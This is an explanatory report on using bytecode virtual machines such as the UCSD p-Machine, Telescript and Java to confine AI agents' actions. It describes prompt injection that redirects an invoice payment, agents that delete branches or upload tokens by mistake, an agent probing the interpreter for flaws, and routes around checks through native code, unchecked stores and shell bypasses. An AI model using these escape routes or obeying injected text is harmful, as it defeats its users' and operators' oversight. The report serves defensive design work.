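# Can a p-code style virtual machine confine an AI agent's actions, and where does it leak?

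## What it means to confine an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary program, which turns the model's output into actions, such as reading a file or sending a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. Confining an agent means keeping it from affecting anything, or passing information to anyone, beyond what its user or operator allowed. A p-code machine is a program that carries out instructions for an imaginary computer. The best known is the p-Machine of the UCSD p-System, a portable operating system that dates from 1977, and it was built to let the same software run on many kinds of hardware. In principle, such a machine might also confine an agent, because software written for the imaginary computer can act only through that computer's instructions and the services the p-code machine provides.

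### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses that text to carry out actions. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform a named operation. The harness performs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

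Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an electricity invoice that is somewhere in the inbox. The harness lets the model answer with short programs that can call three services. `read_mail` returns messages from the inbox, `find_payee` looks up a company in a directory and returns its account, and `pay` sends an amount to an account. In the first round, the model writes a program that calls `read_mail`, and the harness runs it and returns the text of the invoice to the model. In the second round, the model writes a program that passes the supplier's name to `find_payee`, then calls `pay` with the account and the amount due. This second program is only text until the harness runs it, so no money moves before then.

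So the obvious place for a check is between the text and its execution. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare the tool call to a system call, the request by which an ordinary program obtains a service from the operating system. They also show the limits of the comparison. Of 116 mechanisms taken from operating-system textbooks, they judged that 11 have a true equivalent in today's agents and that 65, most of them protections, are missing.

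Much of the checking of AI agents' actions now depends on a person's or a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the actions it asked them about, which suggests that many had stopped reading. Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model decide. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second model let 17% through. This has been the default for new sessions on most plans since 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A virtual machine can instead leave out the service for deleting files, so that nobody has to judge whether a deletion is wise.

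### Interpreter, bytecode, guest and host

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions one at a time and carries them out. The instructions in this report are bytecode, or p-code, which a compiler produces from source text as compact codes for an imaginary computer. To add 2 and 3, a typical bytecode program puts 2 on a stack, puts 3 on top of it, and then issues an "add" instruction. The interpreter replaces the two numbers with 5 and moves on to the next instruction.

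A teaching example that the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth published in 1976 shows how little a p-code machine can do. It has eight instructions, which load a constant, load or store a variable, do arithmetic and comparisons, call a procedure, reserve space on the stack, and jump to another instruction with or without a condition. None of them opens a file or a network connection. The interpreter prints each value as the program stores it. The program's only other effect on the outside world is to use electricity, which it can do indefinitely by jumping back to its own beginning.

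The code inside the machine is the guest, and the system outside that runs the machine is the host. The guest can only compute on its own, so the host offers host calls, such as `read_mail`, `find_payee` and `pay`, which the guest can request but only the host can perform. These calls form the execution boundary, which every action must cross and where the host can refuse it. This assumes that the runtime, the whole program that executes the bytecode, has no serious faults. Many runtimes translate bytecode into machine code for speed. The guest's instructions then run directly on the real processor, so the boundary depends on the translation being correct.

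### Three places for the machine

A virtual machine can enclose the code that the model writes. In the invoice example, the guest is the short program that calls `find_payee` and `pay`, while the harness, the passwords and the connection to the bank stay on the host. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a practical reason for this division. The company's engineers first put the harness, the access tokens and the model's code in a single container, which is a partition that an operating system draws around a group of processes. Anyone who could get the model to read its own environment could then obtain the tokens. The engineers moved the harness out, made the container one of the tools the harness calls, and put the tokens where code in the container cannot reach them. A container is not a bytecode machine, but both require a decision about what to leave outside.

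Running a tool's own code inside a virtual machine protects against faults or malice in that code. If a stranger wrote `find_payee`, for example, the machine could let it search its directory and do nothing else. The tool would still look up whatever company the model named, even if that was the wrong one. Confining the model's shell commands, in turn, does not confine the other tools it uses. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers the built-in tool that runs those commands. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, have to supply their own safeguards.

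The machine can also enclose the whole harness, including all its tools. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor in this position, argues that a monitor where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares, while one at the outer edge intercepts every effect, because the isolation around the agent leaves no other way out. But a payment is likely to appear at the outer edge as network traffic, whereas at the dispatch point it is a `pay` call that includes the account and amount. *Kairos* acknowledges that authorisation often depends on where data came from, which its monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which no one can fully specify in advance.

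A virtual machine that holds only a tool or only code the model writes does not include the model's own computation. A virtual machine around the whole harness can include it if the model runs on the same computer. Often the model runs elsewhere. Codex, for example, sends requests to its model over the network. A virtual machine therefore mostly limits the consequences of the model's text. A harness with a remote model also needs at least one open connection, which carries the contents of the user's invoice to whoever operates the model.

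### The reference monitor

The standard test for a boundary of this kind comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study panel's main worry was the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs in order to subvert the machine's controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, puts forward the reference monitor as the defence. It is a checker that compares every attempt by any program to use other programs, data or devices with a list of what is allowed. Whatever hardware and software implements it must meet three conditions:

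1. It must be tamper-proof. If a guest can alter the checker, the checker's verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be in the path. If checking lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

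Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, much like a reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several exercises had also succeeded in breaking into it. A bytecode machine has the same weak point. The interpreter can check every instruction of the guest, but the code behind `pay` runs on the host with the host's powers, so that code has to be correct too.

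Anderson also thought that a software interpreter might serve as the reference monitor for a system that only answers queries, but that general programming would need hardware support for efficiency. Efficiency probably matters less for a guest that compares a few strings and makes three calls. Anderson has another reservation that has held up better. The second volume warns that forcing users to work through an interpreter reduces the threat but doesn't remove it, because a malicious user can still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters and badly timed interruptions.

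*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to apply this idea to an agent. A monitor intercepts each proposed tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and notifies the agent. Otherwise, the tool runs and the new state becomes the current one.

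Existing agents often fall short of this. Li and colleagues find that rules written into the prompt ("never pay more than 200 euros") satisfy none of the three conditions. Such a rule works only when the model happens to follow it, other text in the same prompt can undermine it, and no one can test a large model exhaustively. They also tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks sat inside individual tools. A write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell, which breaches the second condition.

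Running an agent in a bytecode machine does not by itself confine its actions. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system that runs agents in WebAssembly, a bytecode format for untrusted code, and offers them 18 host calls. Its author had claimed that checks covered 100% of 123 paths from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after a recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, with checks on 43. On the author's measurements, the host calls were fully covered. Six of the disclosed gaps were in the route by which ordinary programs call the system's kernel. This is mildly encouraging for bytecode as a boundary, but it also shows that there can be other routes into the system.

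### Capabilities and ambient authority

A monitor that meets all three conditions still enforces only the permissions it is given, so the form of those permissions matters. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, is enough to prove that the holder may use the object it names. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, consider it crucial that a capability combines naming a resource with granting access to it.

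Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone permitted to enter. Unix files work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting credentials, and the permissions of the account it runs under determine whether the request succeeds.

Most agents on people's own computers work with ambient authority. Li and colleagues observe that, by default, the model's output takes effect with the user's full permissions, whether it follows from the user's request or from something in a downloaded file. An agent asked to correct one spelling mistake may therefore be able to delete the user's photographs.

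A bytecode guest can start with no access and receive host calls one by one, so a host call resembles a capability. The protection depends on how narrow the calls are. A `pay` call that accepts any account and any amount lets the guest spend the user's whole balance. The harness could instead supply a version for this task alone, fixed to the supplier's account and limited to 200 euros, and the guest would have no way to express a different payment. But someone has to choose the account and the limit before the code runs, and may have to rely on information from the same untrusted inbox.

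### Where the harm comes from

Some harm comes from an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic's incident log describes one agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a case adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Because no one in these cases is trying to get past the boundary, a fairly simple limit may be enough to contain the damage.

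Prompt injection allows an outsider to influence the agent's actions. NIST, the American standards institute, describes attackers who place malicious instructions in data that an agent may read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it into harmful actions. In the invoice example, an attacker could write in the message that the supplier has a new account. Anderson's scheme assumed that the system had already established which user each program was working for. That assumption is doubtful here, because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as text in one prompt, and the model cannot reliably separate them.

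The remaining possibility is that the agent itself works against its limits to pursue a goal its user does not share. Like the malicious user of 1972, such an agent has legitimate access, writes programs, and can examine the interpreter for flaws. A successful injection can produce the same behaviour for as long as it lasts. Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. This is right for harmful actions that a rule can detect, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes a payment to the wrong account from a correct one.

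### Four questions for any boundary

Anderson's conditions mainly concern whether code can bypass the checker. An agent with real powers raises further questions, and a boundary that handles one well can still handle another badly.

1. Can code bypass it? A flaw in the runtime, or a route that nobody placed behind the checks, makes every rule about `pay` irrelevant.
2. Can permitted calls do harm? *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, comes with a warning that fits `find_payee` exactly: a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule. Here the program uses its own legitimate power on behalf of someone who lacks it, a situation known as the confused deputy.
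3. Can information get out? `read_mail` opens private correspondence to the guest, and `pay` sends something to a party outside. Information can also leave through a covert channel, something never meant to carry it, such as the timing of actions.
4. Can the code exhaust resources? Even Wirth's eight instructions allow an endless loop, and an agent's loop also spends money on every query to the model. Working harnesses therefore cap the number of steps, the depth of recursion, the running time and the cost, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe. Even counting needs some care. If a payment fails after the monitor has approved it, the outcome may be unknown, and *Agenra* charges the attempt against the agent's quota anyway.

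## What the p-Machine's manuals show about protection

The case for using a p-code machine as a boundary assumes that a program compiled for it can act only through a fixed set of instructions. Wirth's teaching machine meets that assumption, but the p-Machine, which ran commercial software, mostly does not. Its manuals describe an instruction that writes to whatever address is on the stack, a way to switch to the real processor's machine code, and a single memory that holds the interpreter, the operating system and the user's data.

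### A system built to move between computers

In late 1974 Kenneth Bowles, who taught the introductory programming course at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), had a group of students start work on a version of the Pascal language for microcomputers. According to IBM's *Internal Architecture Guide for the UCSD p-System Version IV.0* (1982), students had been using a large shared computer known on campus as "The Beast". It was often slow, and its accounting system and the sensitive information it stored kept them from working on it freely. The new course used small computers and expected each student to buy a floppy disk to hold the system and their own programs.

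Separating the users removed a protection problem. A student working alone at a microcomputer with a personal disk could damage little except their own work, so the designers probably saw little need to protect one program from another.

IEEE Spectrum's *Java's Forgotten Forebear* traces the p-machine, a software solution to the need for portability, to Urs Ammann, a student of Wirth's in Zurich. UCSD explained that moving the whole system to a new processor then required rewriting only the interpreter. EDP Analyzer (1981) describes a project team that wanted the same software on a range of Texas Instruments computers and chose the p-System in late 1979. SofTech Microsystems was selling it by then. *Oral history interview with John Brackett and Doug Ross* (2004) attributes the p-System's demise to failed negotiations with IBM and to the high performance of Lotus 1-2-3, a rival spreadsheet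 program.

The manuals are good evidence of what the designers intended and what they told programmers to expect. They are weaker evidence of how a particular copy behaved, because each type of processor needed its own interpreter. IBM's guide states that it is not a definition for interpreter writers and that no such definition existed yet. *How to Build*, the notes of a project restoring the system, reports that the source code of many interpreters is still missing. Where the manuals describe no protection, programmers could not count on any, although a particular interpreter may have supplied some. The manuals also cannot show whether anyone tried to break out.

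### How the machine runs a program

UCSD's *Pseudo Machine Architecture* (1978), the manual for version I.5, describes a computer with 16-bit words and seven registers that point into memory. One points to the next instruction, one to the top of the stack and one to the top of the heap. The other four keep track of the running procedure, its variables and its code. The stack starts at the high end of memory and grows downwards. It holds the values of a calculation in progress, a record for each unfinished procedure, and the program's code. The heap, which holds variables the program creates as it runs, starts at the low end and grows towards the stack.

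The interpreter fetches and carries out one instruction at a time, so it regains control after each one. On IBM's version, pressing the BREAK key made the interpreter stop before the next instruction, so a person could stop a program that was stuck in a loop.

Suppose a program keeps the amounts due on ten invoices in an array called `due`, with elements numbered 0 to 9. The Pascal statement `due[i] := 120 + 24` adds the tax to one of them. Let `i` be 3, let the array begin at address 2000, and let each address hold one word. In the instructions of the 1978 manual, a compiler could translate the statement like this:

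| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| `LAO due` | pushes the address of the array | 2000 |
| `LDO i` | pushes the value of `i` | 2000, 3 |
| `SLDC 0` | pushes the lowest valid index | 2000, 3, 0 |
| `SLDC 9` | pushes the highest valid index | 2000, 3, 0, 9 |
| `CHK` | checks that 3 lies between 0 and 9, then removes the two limits | 2000, 3 |
| `IXA 1` | computes the address of element 3 | 2003 |
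| `SLDC 120` | pushes 120 | 2003, 120 |
| `SLDC 24` | pushes 24 | 2003, 120, 24 |
| `ADI` | adds the top two values | 2003, 144 |
| `STO` | stores 144 at address 2003 | empty |

If `i` were 12, `CHK` would fail. The interpreter would then abandon the instruction, record an error code and call the operating system's error routine.

### From a Pascal statement to a device

None of those ten instructions accesses a device. To do that, a program needs the `CSP` ("call standard procedure") instruction, followed by the procedure's number. Some standard procedures only compute mathematical functions such as sine, while others move blocks of memory or perform input and output. Those that access devices are written in native code (machine code for the real processor) and are the p-Machine's equivalent of host calls.

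UCSD's *The Pascal Level*, part of a description of input and output in version 2.0, together with UCSD's introduction to the same document, gives the route from a program to a printer or disk:

1. The programmer writes an ordinary Pascal statement such as `WRITELN`.
2. The compiler and the operating system, which itself consists mostly of p-code, turn this into a call to a routine named `UNITWRITE`. The call includes a device number, the address of the data and the number of bytes, and for a disk also the number of a block.
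3. `CSP` transfers the call to the Runtime Support Package, the part of the interpreter that deals with devices and urgent tasks. This code checks the parameters.
4. The package calls the BIOS, a set of routines written for one particular computer, which operates the device.

Version IV.0 kept this arrangement but changed how programs reach the device routines, which they call as procedures of the operating system's central unit. In that version, `CSP` stands for an unrelated instruction that copies text.

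UCSD lists just five device routines, which read, write, reset a device, check whether it is busy, and wait for it. The devices have fixed numbers, such as 1 for the console, 4 for the first disk and 6 for the printer. This at first appears to be an excellent execution boundary, because anyone who wanted to control p-code's effects on the outside world would have very few routines to change.

But the parameter check in step 3 is meant to catch malformed requests. UCSD's listed completion codes cover an illegal device number, an illegal block number and an attempt to write to a write-protected disk. None covers a valid request that the program has no right to make. Programs may also call `UNITWRITE` directly, without going through files, and can even address a disk by its physical sectors. Because files exist only in the operating system's p-code, one level up, a program that writes directly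 to numbered blocks can overwrite any file on the disk, including the operating system's own. In IBM's disk directory layout, each entry records a file's name, kind, position and date, but not its owner.

Every program also has these routines from the start. IBM states that the unit containing them is available as segment 1 of every separately compiled piece of a program. This is a pure form of ambient authority, since a program that only adds up invoices has the same power over the disks as the utility that manages them.

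### A store that accepts any address

The last instruction in the trace, `STO`, takes two values from the stack and stores the upper one at the address given by the lower one. The 1978 manual puts no limit on that address. The interpreter keeps no record of which addresses belong to `due`, so it treats 2003 and 2500 the same way. Only `CHK`, a separate instruction that the compiler had placed earlier, kept the store inside the array. Without `CHK` and the two limits before it, the program would behave the same for every valid index, but an index of 500 would make it overwrite whatever was at address 2500 with 144.

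The instruction set does not require a compiler to include `CHK`. IBM's account of how the system loads a program also does not mention inspecting the program's instructions. The loader finds the pieces of code, builds tables that connect them, and starts the program. Java and WebAssembly later made it standard to inspect code before running it.

Some instructions contain checks. In the 1978 version, the instruction for picking a character out of a string compares the position with the string's current length. The instruction that copies one string into another compares the source's length with the declared size of the destination, but that size is a number in the program's own code, so a program can defeat the check by giving the wrong size. In version IV.0, the check on string positions also became a separate instruction, `CSTR`, which left more of the responsibility with the compiler.

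The built-in routines came with similar conditions. In the manual for version II.0, UCSD (1979) assumes that users are experienced and leaves any necessary range or validity checks to them. It warns that some routines can easily make the system "die a horrible death". IBM warns that the routines that reserve and release heap space do little checking, that misusing them is likely to crash the system, and that a crash is "the least mysterious of the symptoms". This was fair advice for someone debugging their own program, but it gives no protection against a program whose author deliberately uses a wrong address.

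The damage such a store could do depends on what memory it can reach. IBM defines an address as a 16-bit "hardware word address", so p-code works with the real machine's addresses. The guide's memory map has the operating system at the high end, followed by the stack, the heap, the stacks of any parallel tasks, and the programs' global data, with the interpreter at the low end. The map doesn't mark any region as protected from p-code writes. On the 1978 machine, the stack contained code as well as data, so a stray store could also change the program's own instructions.

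The IBM version leaves some room for doubt. The 8088 processor adds a base address to every 16-bit address, so a programmer writing an interpreter could have chosen a base that put part of it out of reach. Version IV.0 could also keep its code pool outside the area shared by the stack and heap, which probably put that code beyond the reach of an ordinary store instruction. However, IBM presents this as a way to free memory and doesn't promise separation.

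The closest thing to a capability in the manuals is the reference that one segment of code uses to call another. In version IV.0, a segment can call only those segments for which it has a local number. The operating system builds the table that maps these numbers to segments, so a program has no number for a segment missing from the table. But the table sits on the heap, in ordinary memory, and one of the call instructions takes a pointer to such an entry from the stack, where a program can put any number. A program can therefore easily forge these references, so they don't meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that a capability be unforgeable.

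### Leaving the instruction set

Even a perfect check on every store would not have confined a p-System program, because version IV.0 does not restrict programs to p-code. A code file may contain p-code, 8088 machine code, or a mixture of the two within one procedure. The `NAT` instruction transfers control to machine code that begins directly after it. The processor then runs that code directly, and the interpreter regains control only if the code returns it. Native code was useful for speed and for operating unusual hardware, and nothing suggests that the designers regarded it as a gap in protection.

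The system also relies on native code being correct in smaller matters. Version IV.0 moves code in memory to make room, and a programmer can mark a native routine as safe to move. IBM describes this mark as the programmer's assertion, which the system does not enforce.

A built-in Pascal procedure named `P_MACHINE` let a programmer insert individual p-code instructions into a Pascal program. IBM's example pushes the address of a field in a record, then the square of a number, and finishes with an explicit `STO`. The compiler's rules about which variables a statement may change do not apply to instructions inserted this way. IBM restricts the procedure to "very low-level system programming" and warns that "Absolutely no protection is provided by this intrinsic or the System". The words "or the System" mean that nothing else provides protection once a program bypasses the compiler's rules.

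Programs could also access the machine's registers. According to *The p-code system*, an enthusiast's description that covers the version for the TI-99/4A home computer, normally only the interpreter uses the registers, but two instructions let programs read and set them. In IBM's version, one of these instructions can change the current task's information block, which includes the limits of the task's stack, so a program could rewrite the values meant to show when its stack has grown too large.

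The *pSystem IV.0 Users Manual* (1981) mentions hardware that executes p-code directly. Such a computer runs the same programs without an interpreter, so it has no software loop where a check could be added.

### Running in a box

The p-System could be a computer's whole operating system, as in IBM's guide, where the computer's start-up code loads the interpreter first and the operating system after it. It could also run in a "box", as a program under another operating system. Inside the box, the p-System still manages what it treats as disks, a screen and a printer. Outside, the disks are files belonging to the host, and the interpreter asks the host to read and write them instead of driving the hardware itself. (The p-System manuals themselves use the word "host" for the processor.)

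A box of this kind protects the host's memory only if the host can protect itself. MS-DOS on the 8088 could not, because that processor could not keep a program out of the rest of memory. A p-System running under MS-DOS would have shared memory with it, so native code inside the box could have overwritten MS-DOS or the p-System itself.

By contrast, the interpreter documented in *UCSD p-System Virtual Machine Reference Manual* (Klebsch, 2010) runs UCSD Pascal as an ordinary process on modern hosts, Linux and BSD. These systems give each process its own memory, and the processor enforces the separation. Even if a Pascal program completely corrupted the interpreter, the memory of other processes would stay intact. This protection comes entirely from the host, since the p-code is decades old and has not become any safer.

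The interpreter also limits what the guest can reach. Whoever starts it names the files that will serve as disks and makes each one read-only, writable, or writable with all changes discarded when the machine stops. Nobody can attach another disk while the system is running. The serial line, which would have connected the guest to other computers, was still on the project's wish list.

For the invoice example, one could put copies of the messages on a read-only disk and give the guest a second, writable disk for its results. The guest could then propose a payment by writing a file, but it could not send the money or pass the messages to anyone over a network. Klebsch's interpreter can also log every p-code instruction it executes to a file. The log is meant for comparison with a recording from an emulated Apple II, but it would also be a complete record of what the guest did.

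This protection depends on the interpreter handling the guest's addresses and lengths correctly. The interpreter normally runs with ambient authority over the user's files, so a guest that took it over could reach those files too. The interpreter's manual calls it "experimental code", and its release notes list past errors in handling values that the guest controls. Version 0.9, from May 2010, corrected two memory-moving routines that had made the interpreter stop abruptly when a program gave a negative length, and a jump instruction that had misread negative limits. The notes do not describe these errors as security flaws, and they may not have been exploitable.

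### The p-Machine as a reference monitor

The original p-Machine design does poorly against Anderson's three conditions. It does better when run as a process on a modern host, mainly because other software then provides some of the protection.

| Condition | As the whole system, version IV.0 | As a process on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | No. Native code shares memory with the interpreter, and p-code stores have no stated limit. | Linux keeps other processes out. Against the guest, it depends on how the interpreter handles addresses. |
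| Always in the path | No. Native code can operate devices without the interpreter. | Yes for p-code, as long as the guest cannot get native code to run. |
| Small enough to analyse | Plausible, but not demonstrated. | Plausible for the interpreter, but the Linux kernel now belongs to the trusted computing base too. |

The design's strongest point is its small size. On a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, the interpreter had to share that space with everything else loaded at the time. The operating system that Anderson rejected as too big to analyse was far larger than that. IBM names compactness and clarity as the main design goals for the BIOS, after correctness, because every byte it occupied was one less for the programmer. Both properties make code easier to verify, although the reason for them was a shortage of memory.

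Besides meeting the three conditions, a reference monitor needs a list of permissions to enforce, and the p-System's manuals describe none. The interpreter has no record of which user a program works for or which disks it may use. Even if it had been tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and fully verified, it would have checked little more than whether a request was correctly formed.

The people who built and sold the p-System promised that programs would move between computers, so it would be unfair to call its lack of protection a failure. The vendor's *UCSD p-System Introduction* (1983) calls portability a major advantage and explains that a manufacturer could install the system by making a few changes to the BIOS. IBM mentions protection in connection with `P_MACHINE` only to say that there is none. Citing the p-System as proof that bytecode confines programs credits it with a property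 its makers never claimed.

### One narrow place to check

The p-System's structure is still useful for building a security boundary. To make the system portable, its designers had to put everything that differed between computers behind a small, well-defined set of calls. A security boundary has to control largely the same things, because a program affects the outside world through devices. The BIOS has only four kinds of call for each device: read, write, control and status. An engineer could replace the routines above the BIOS with ones that check the device number, block number and byte count of every request against a list of permissions, without changing the Pascal programs.

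The machine would need two repairs before that check could confine anything. First, the interpreter would have to limit every store to the guest's own memory, whether or not the compiler had included a `CHK`. The limit could be coarse. A store past the end of `due` might still corrupt the guest's other data, but it could not reach the interpreter. Second, the machine would have to remove native code or make it a service that only the host can provide. The extra comparison on every store would slow programs down, and programs that relied on native code for speed or special hardware would stop working.

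The position of the check also determines what a rule can express. At `UNITWRITE`, a rule can forbid all writing to the second disk, but it cannot easily protect one file, because the request contains a block number and the file's name exists only in the p-code above. The BIOS receives printer output one character at a time. A payment sent as bytes over a serial line would be as hard to judge as network traffic at the outer edge of a harness, so the host would do better to add a separate `pay` routine.

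## What later bytecode machines added, and how they fared

Three later bytecode machines added protections that the p-Machine lacked. Telescript, from the early 1990s, gave each program a list of limits. Java, which Sun Microsystems released in 1995, inspected bytecode before running it and referred dangerous requests to a central checker. WebAssembly, from 2017, gives each guest program its own memory and only the services the host supplies. Telescript was gone within a few years, and Java's developers have since disabled the central checker. WebAssembly runs in almost every browser.

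### Telescript's permits

General Magic, a software company, designed Telescript for programs that move between computers while they run. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives the example of deleting old files on a distant server. With ordinary network requests, the user's computer has to request a list of files and then send a separate request for each deletion. A program that travels to the server needs only the message that carries it there. General Magic called such a program an agent, but it contained no language model and followed its programmer's code. A compiler translated that code into a lower-level language, and an interpreter, called the engine, ran it.

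The operator of a server therefore had to run code from strangers, much as a harness has to run code from a model. Telescript's protection was the permit, a list of limits that the engine enforced. According to General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), some entries allowed or forbade an action, such as travelling, creating another program or charging another program for a service. Others limited a program's lifetime in seconds, size in bytes and spending in "teleclicks", the unit for charges. General Magic called these entries capabilities, but they were not unforgeable references of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described.

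Three parties could each set a permit: the person or organisation behind the program, the operator of the group of computers it had entered (a region), and the service it was visiting (a place). For each entry, the engine applied the strictest of the three. The limits might combine like this:

| Entry | Program's own permit | Region's permit | Place's permit | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
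| May create other programs | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lifetime in seconds | 3,600 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| Teleclicks | unlimited | 500 | 200 | 200 |

A program could not escape its limits by creating helpers, because it could give them only powers it had itself and had to share its allowance with them. If a program tried a forbidden action, the engine blocked it and raised an error that the program could handle. If the program used up its lifetime or allowance, the engine terminated it. A program could also set temporary limits on itself. In White's example, a shopping program limits itself to 90% of its time and computation while it waits for a lower price, so that it can still travel home if the wait takes too long.

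General Magic states that permits were mainly meant to prevent programs from using resources in unintended amounts. They dealt well with resource exhaustion, but much less well with permitted calls that do harm. In the invoice example, a permit could have capped the total charges, but it could not have specified which supplier to pay. The language's protected references came closer to capabilities. A place could give a visitor a protected reference that let it read an object but not change it. White's shopping program receives the warehouse's catalogue through such a reference, so the engine would stop the program from lowering a price.

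Telescript ended for commercial reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996) reported that PersonaLink was the only commercial online service using Telescript and had attracted little business. AT&T closed it that August, two years after launch, as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet (AT&T, 1996). General Magic (1996) reported licensing revenue of $197,000 for the third quarter, down from almost $2.7 million a year earlier. Pen-Based Computing's *Magic Reemerges From Drawing Board* (1997) also blames the Internet, which caught General Magic off guard. The company later sold Telescript as part of a web-server package and then withdrew it, according to *D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998).

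None of these accounts mentions a security failure, but this is weak evidence that permits worked, because Telescript ran on a small commercial network and, as Gray and colleagues note, assumed that every machine in it was trustworthy. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, General Magic's own engineers Tardo and Valente (1996) considered its security sufficient for a first generation of applications under certain operating restrictions. They described safely hosting arbitrary, previously unseen programs as the ultimate goal, and a harness needs to do this when it runs code a model has just written.

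### Java's verifier, class loaders and Security Manager

Java faced a much harder test because people ran strangers' code just by following a link. Netscape soon built Java into the leading browser of the time, and a web page could then deliver an applet, a small program that ran inside the visitor's browser.

An attacker can write Java bytecode by hand and ignore the compiler's rules. The p-Machine would have run such a program. Java's runtime first passes code from the network to a verifier, which works out the types of the values on the stack at each instruction without running the code. The verifier rejects the program if an instruction would use a number as a reference to an object. Java bytecode also has no equivalent of the p-Machine's `STO`, which stores a value at any address. To change `due[3]`, a program supplies a reference to the array, the index 3 and the new value. The instruction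 itself compares the index with the array's length, so the compiler can no longer leave this check out.

A class is Java's basic unit of code, and a class loader finds it when another class refers to it by name. The runtime records which loader found each class, so it can distinguish code on the user's disk from code that arrived over the network.

The Security Manager used those records to determine what a program was allowed to do. Library routines called it before opening files or network connections. It searched the call stack, the list of procedures that have started but not yet finished, and if it found a class loaded from the network, it applied the rules for applets.

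This was too crude, because trusted code sometimes has to do things for untrusted code that the untrusted code may not do itself. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, a proposal for changing Java, give the example of a program that asks for the local time. To answer, Java's time library has to read a file of time zones, even if the program itself has no permission to read files. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997), in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, describe the solution that Netscape and Microsoft adopted. In this example, it would work as follows:

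1. The time library declares that it is using its own right to read files, and the runtime marks the library's entry on the call stack.
2. The library calls the routine that opens files, which asks for permission.
3. The checker reads the stack from the newest entry to the oldest. It reaches the library's mark before it reaches the untrusted program, so it allows the request.
4. When the library finishes, its entry leaves the stack and the mark disappears with it.

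If the program tried to open the file directly, the checker would find the program's own entry first and refuse. The same would happen if the library called one of the program's routines while the mark was in place, because that routine's entry would be newer than the mark. Wallach and colleagues call this kind of trick a luring attack. When the search reached the end of the stack without finding either a mark or a forbidden class, Netscape's browser refused the request and Microsoft's allowed it.

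Stack inspection is seriously limited for an AI agent because the stack records which code led to a request, but not where the data came from. Suppose a trusted routine reads an account number from a stranger's email and passes it to `pay`. All the code on the stack is trusted, so the checker allows the payment. Stack inspection can stop an untrusted program from misusing a trusted tool, but it can't stop a prompt injection from influencing what the tool does.

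### What researchers found in 1996

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, examined HotJava, Sun's own browser, and Netscape Navigator 2.0 within a year of Java's release. They found many flaws, which fall into several classes:

| Class of flaw | What an applet could do |
|---|---|
| Few limits on resources | Use up processor time or memory, or block parts of the browser |
| Unintended channels | Exchange information with third parties, although the rules allowed contact only with the applet's own server |
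| Mistakes in the runtime and libraries | Connect to forbidden machines or, in early versions, overwrite the runtime's memory |
| Weak separation between applets | Slow down or stop other applets |
| Differences between the Java language and its bytecode | Defeat the type system and change variables anywhere, including the Security Manager's |

Sun told the researchers that it considered attacks on resources a low priority. Sun and Netscape issued repairs for several of the other flaws.

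Perhaps the most serious problems came from differences between the Java language and its bytecode. Several security classes relied on a language rule that the compiler enforced, but the verifier accepted bytecode that broke it. The p-Machine's `CHK` had the same weakness. The consequences went further in Java because the type system also protected the Security Manager from tampering, so one gap in the verifier's rules was enough to undermine both.

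Dean and colleagues compared the Security Manager with a reference monitor and found it weak on all three of Anderson's conditions. It did not check every request, because library programmers had to remember to call it, and if they forgot, the request went through. It was not tamper-proof, for the reason above. Nobody could verify it, because the Java language had no precise formal definition. They also found that nobody had identified the trusted computing base. The parts that had to work correctly were scattered through the verifier, the interpreter, the libraries and the browser.

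Repairing Java's class loaders took years. In July 1998, Balfanz, Dean and Felten reported that they were still unsafe after changes in two versions of Java. An attacker needed a second flaw to exploit the problem, and Netscape's browser had one. The book *Securing Java* concludes from another attack that the design of class loaders was still not right after several iterations.

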